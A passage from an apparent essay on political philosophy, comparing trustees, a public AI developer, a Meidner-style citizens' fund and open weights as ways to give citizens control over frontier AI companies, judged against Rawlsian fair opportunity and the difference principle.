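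**Trustees.** Congress could require every frontier developer to have trustees like Anthropic's, who choose most of the directors. Because trustees can act only through the directors they choose, they would be slow in an emergency. If they chose their own successors by private invitation, the arrangement would fail the test of fair opportunity and give citizens no more say than before. Public appointment with fixed terms would address both problems but make it easier for a government to fill the posts with allies. A weaker version, with one public seat on a board of nine, would mainly provide information, since the other eight directors could outvote its holder.

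**A public developer.** Furendal's models for publicly funded AI include the Apollo programme and proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. He thinks such a project could attract good engineers, since many care about more than their salaries. He answers the objection that private companies innovate faster by saying that voters may reasonably want to decide how fast AI should advance. The cost has grown since he wrote. He cites an estimate of about $190 million to train Google's best model in 2023, whereas Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power now total roughly $800 billion, more than twice the inflation-adjusted cost of the Apollo programme. Much of this computing power, however, will serve paying customers.

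A public developer could either replace the private ones or compete with them. If it controlled the only frontier AI, its officials would have as much power as the five, and there would be none of the competing firms that Rawls expected under liberal socialism. A public competitor would be less dangerous. It could offer what Furendal calls a "public option", a model available to everybody at a fixed and reasonable price. Hospitals could then switch if the five threatened to cut them off, provided the public model was good enough and had enough capacity to serve them.

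Furendal discusses one version of a citizens' fund in which companies hand over part of their profits as shares. The Swedish trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed a similar scheme in the 1970s. Each year, large firms would issue new shares worth 20 per cent of their profits to funds run by employees' representatives. If yearly profits were 10 per cent of a company's value, such a fund would own half the company after 35 years. If profits were 4 per cent, as they might be in a company whose investors expect rapid growth, it would take 87 years. A company with no profits would hand over nothing. Sweden adopted a much weaker version in 1984, and a new government abolished it in the early 1990s.

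Senator Sanders proposes transferring half the stock immediately, which would avoid the wait but not the problem of special share classes. At Anthropic, the founders' share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so a fund with half of the remaining votes would cast only about 25 per cent. The law would have to change the voting rules as well as the ownership. Even then, citizens would gain a say only if they could influence how the fund's board voted.

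**Open weights.** Furendal notes that developers released most foundation models openly in 2023, but kept the most prominent ones closed. If the five published the weights of their best model, people without enough computers to run it could at least choose among companies that ran copies for them. But open release is hard to combine with licensing, because a regulator cannot order a developer to shut down copies that other people run.

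### From classification to design

If control of AI is only a form of wealth, either cash or a fund with non-voting shares is enough. Furendal's arguments about training data and tax revenue lead to the same result. On this view, regulators might still block dangerous models for the same reason they block dangerous medicines, but they would not be correcting an unjust distribution of authority.

The answer changes if control is an office in a private association, because the law's main task is then to preserve people's alternatives. Open weights and a public competitor both help. Licensing could reduce those alternatives if only the largest companies could afford to comply.

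Once control of an AI that people cannot avoid counts as an office within the basic structure, the legislature must be able to overrule whoever runs it. Licensing could achieve this if the law also required the company to maintain essential services. A public developer could also achieve it if voters could remove its officials. Trustees or shareholder votes alone would not be enough, because neither gives the legislature any authority.

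If those protections are in place, the choice of design depends on whether the difference principle counts authority as well as income. Someone who includes authority in the index has a reason to want a fund whose board citizens elect, or trustees whom citizens choose, because these would give people more say. Someone who counts only income should choose whichever permitted design pays the least advantaged most, even if it leaves them with little say. In either case, fair opportunity requires that people have a fair chance of reaching the powerful new posts that every design except open weights creates for regulators, trustees, officials or fund managers.

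The institutions also differ in whether they give people in other countries any control. Furendal points out that nationalising Silicon Valley's largest companies might empower Americans but would leave most of the world without influence. The same is true of the three bills in Congress and of any fund that represents one country's citizens. A nurse in Nairobi would gain some control only from open weights, and only if her clinic had the computers to run them. If the basic structure is global, the regulator, the trustees or the fund's board would therefore have to answer to people in other countries too.
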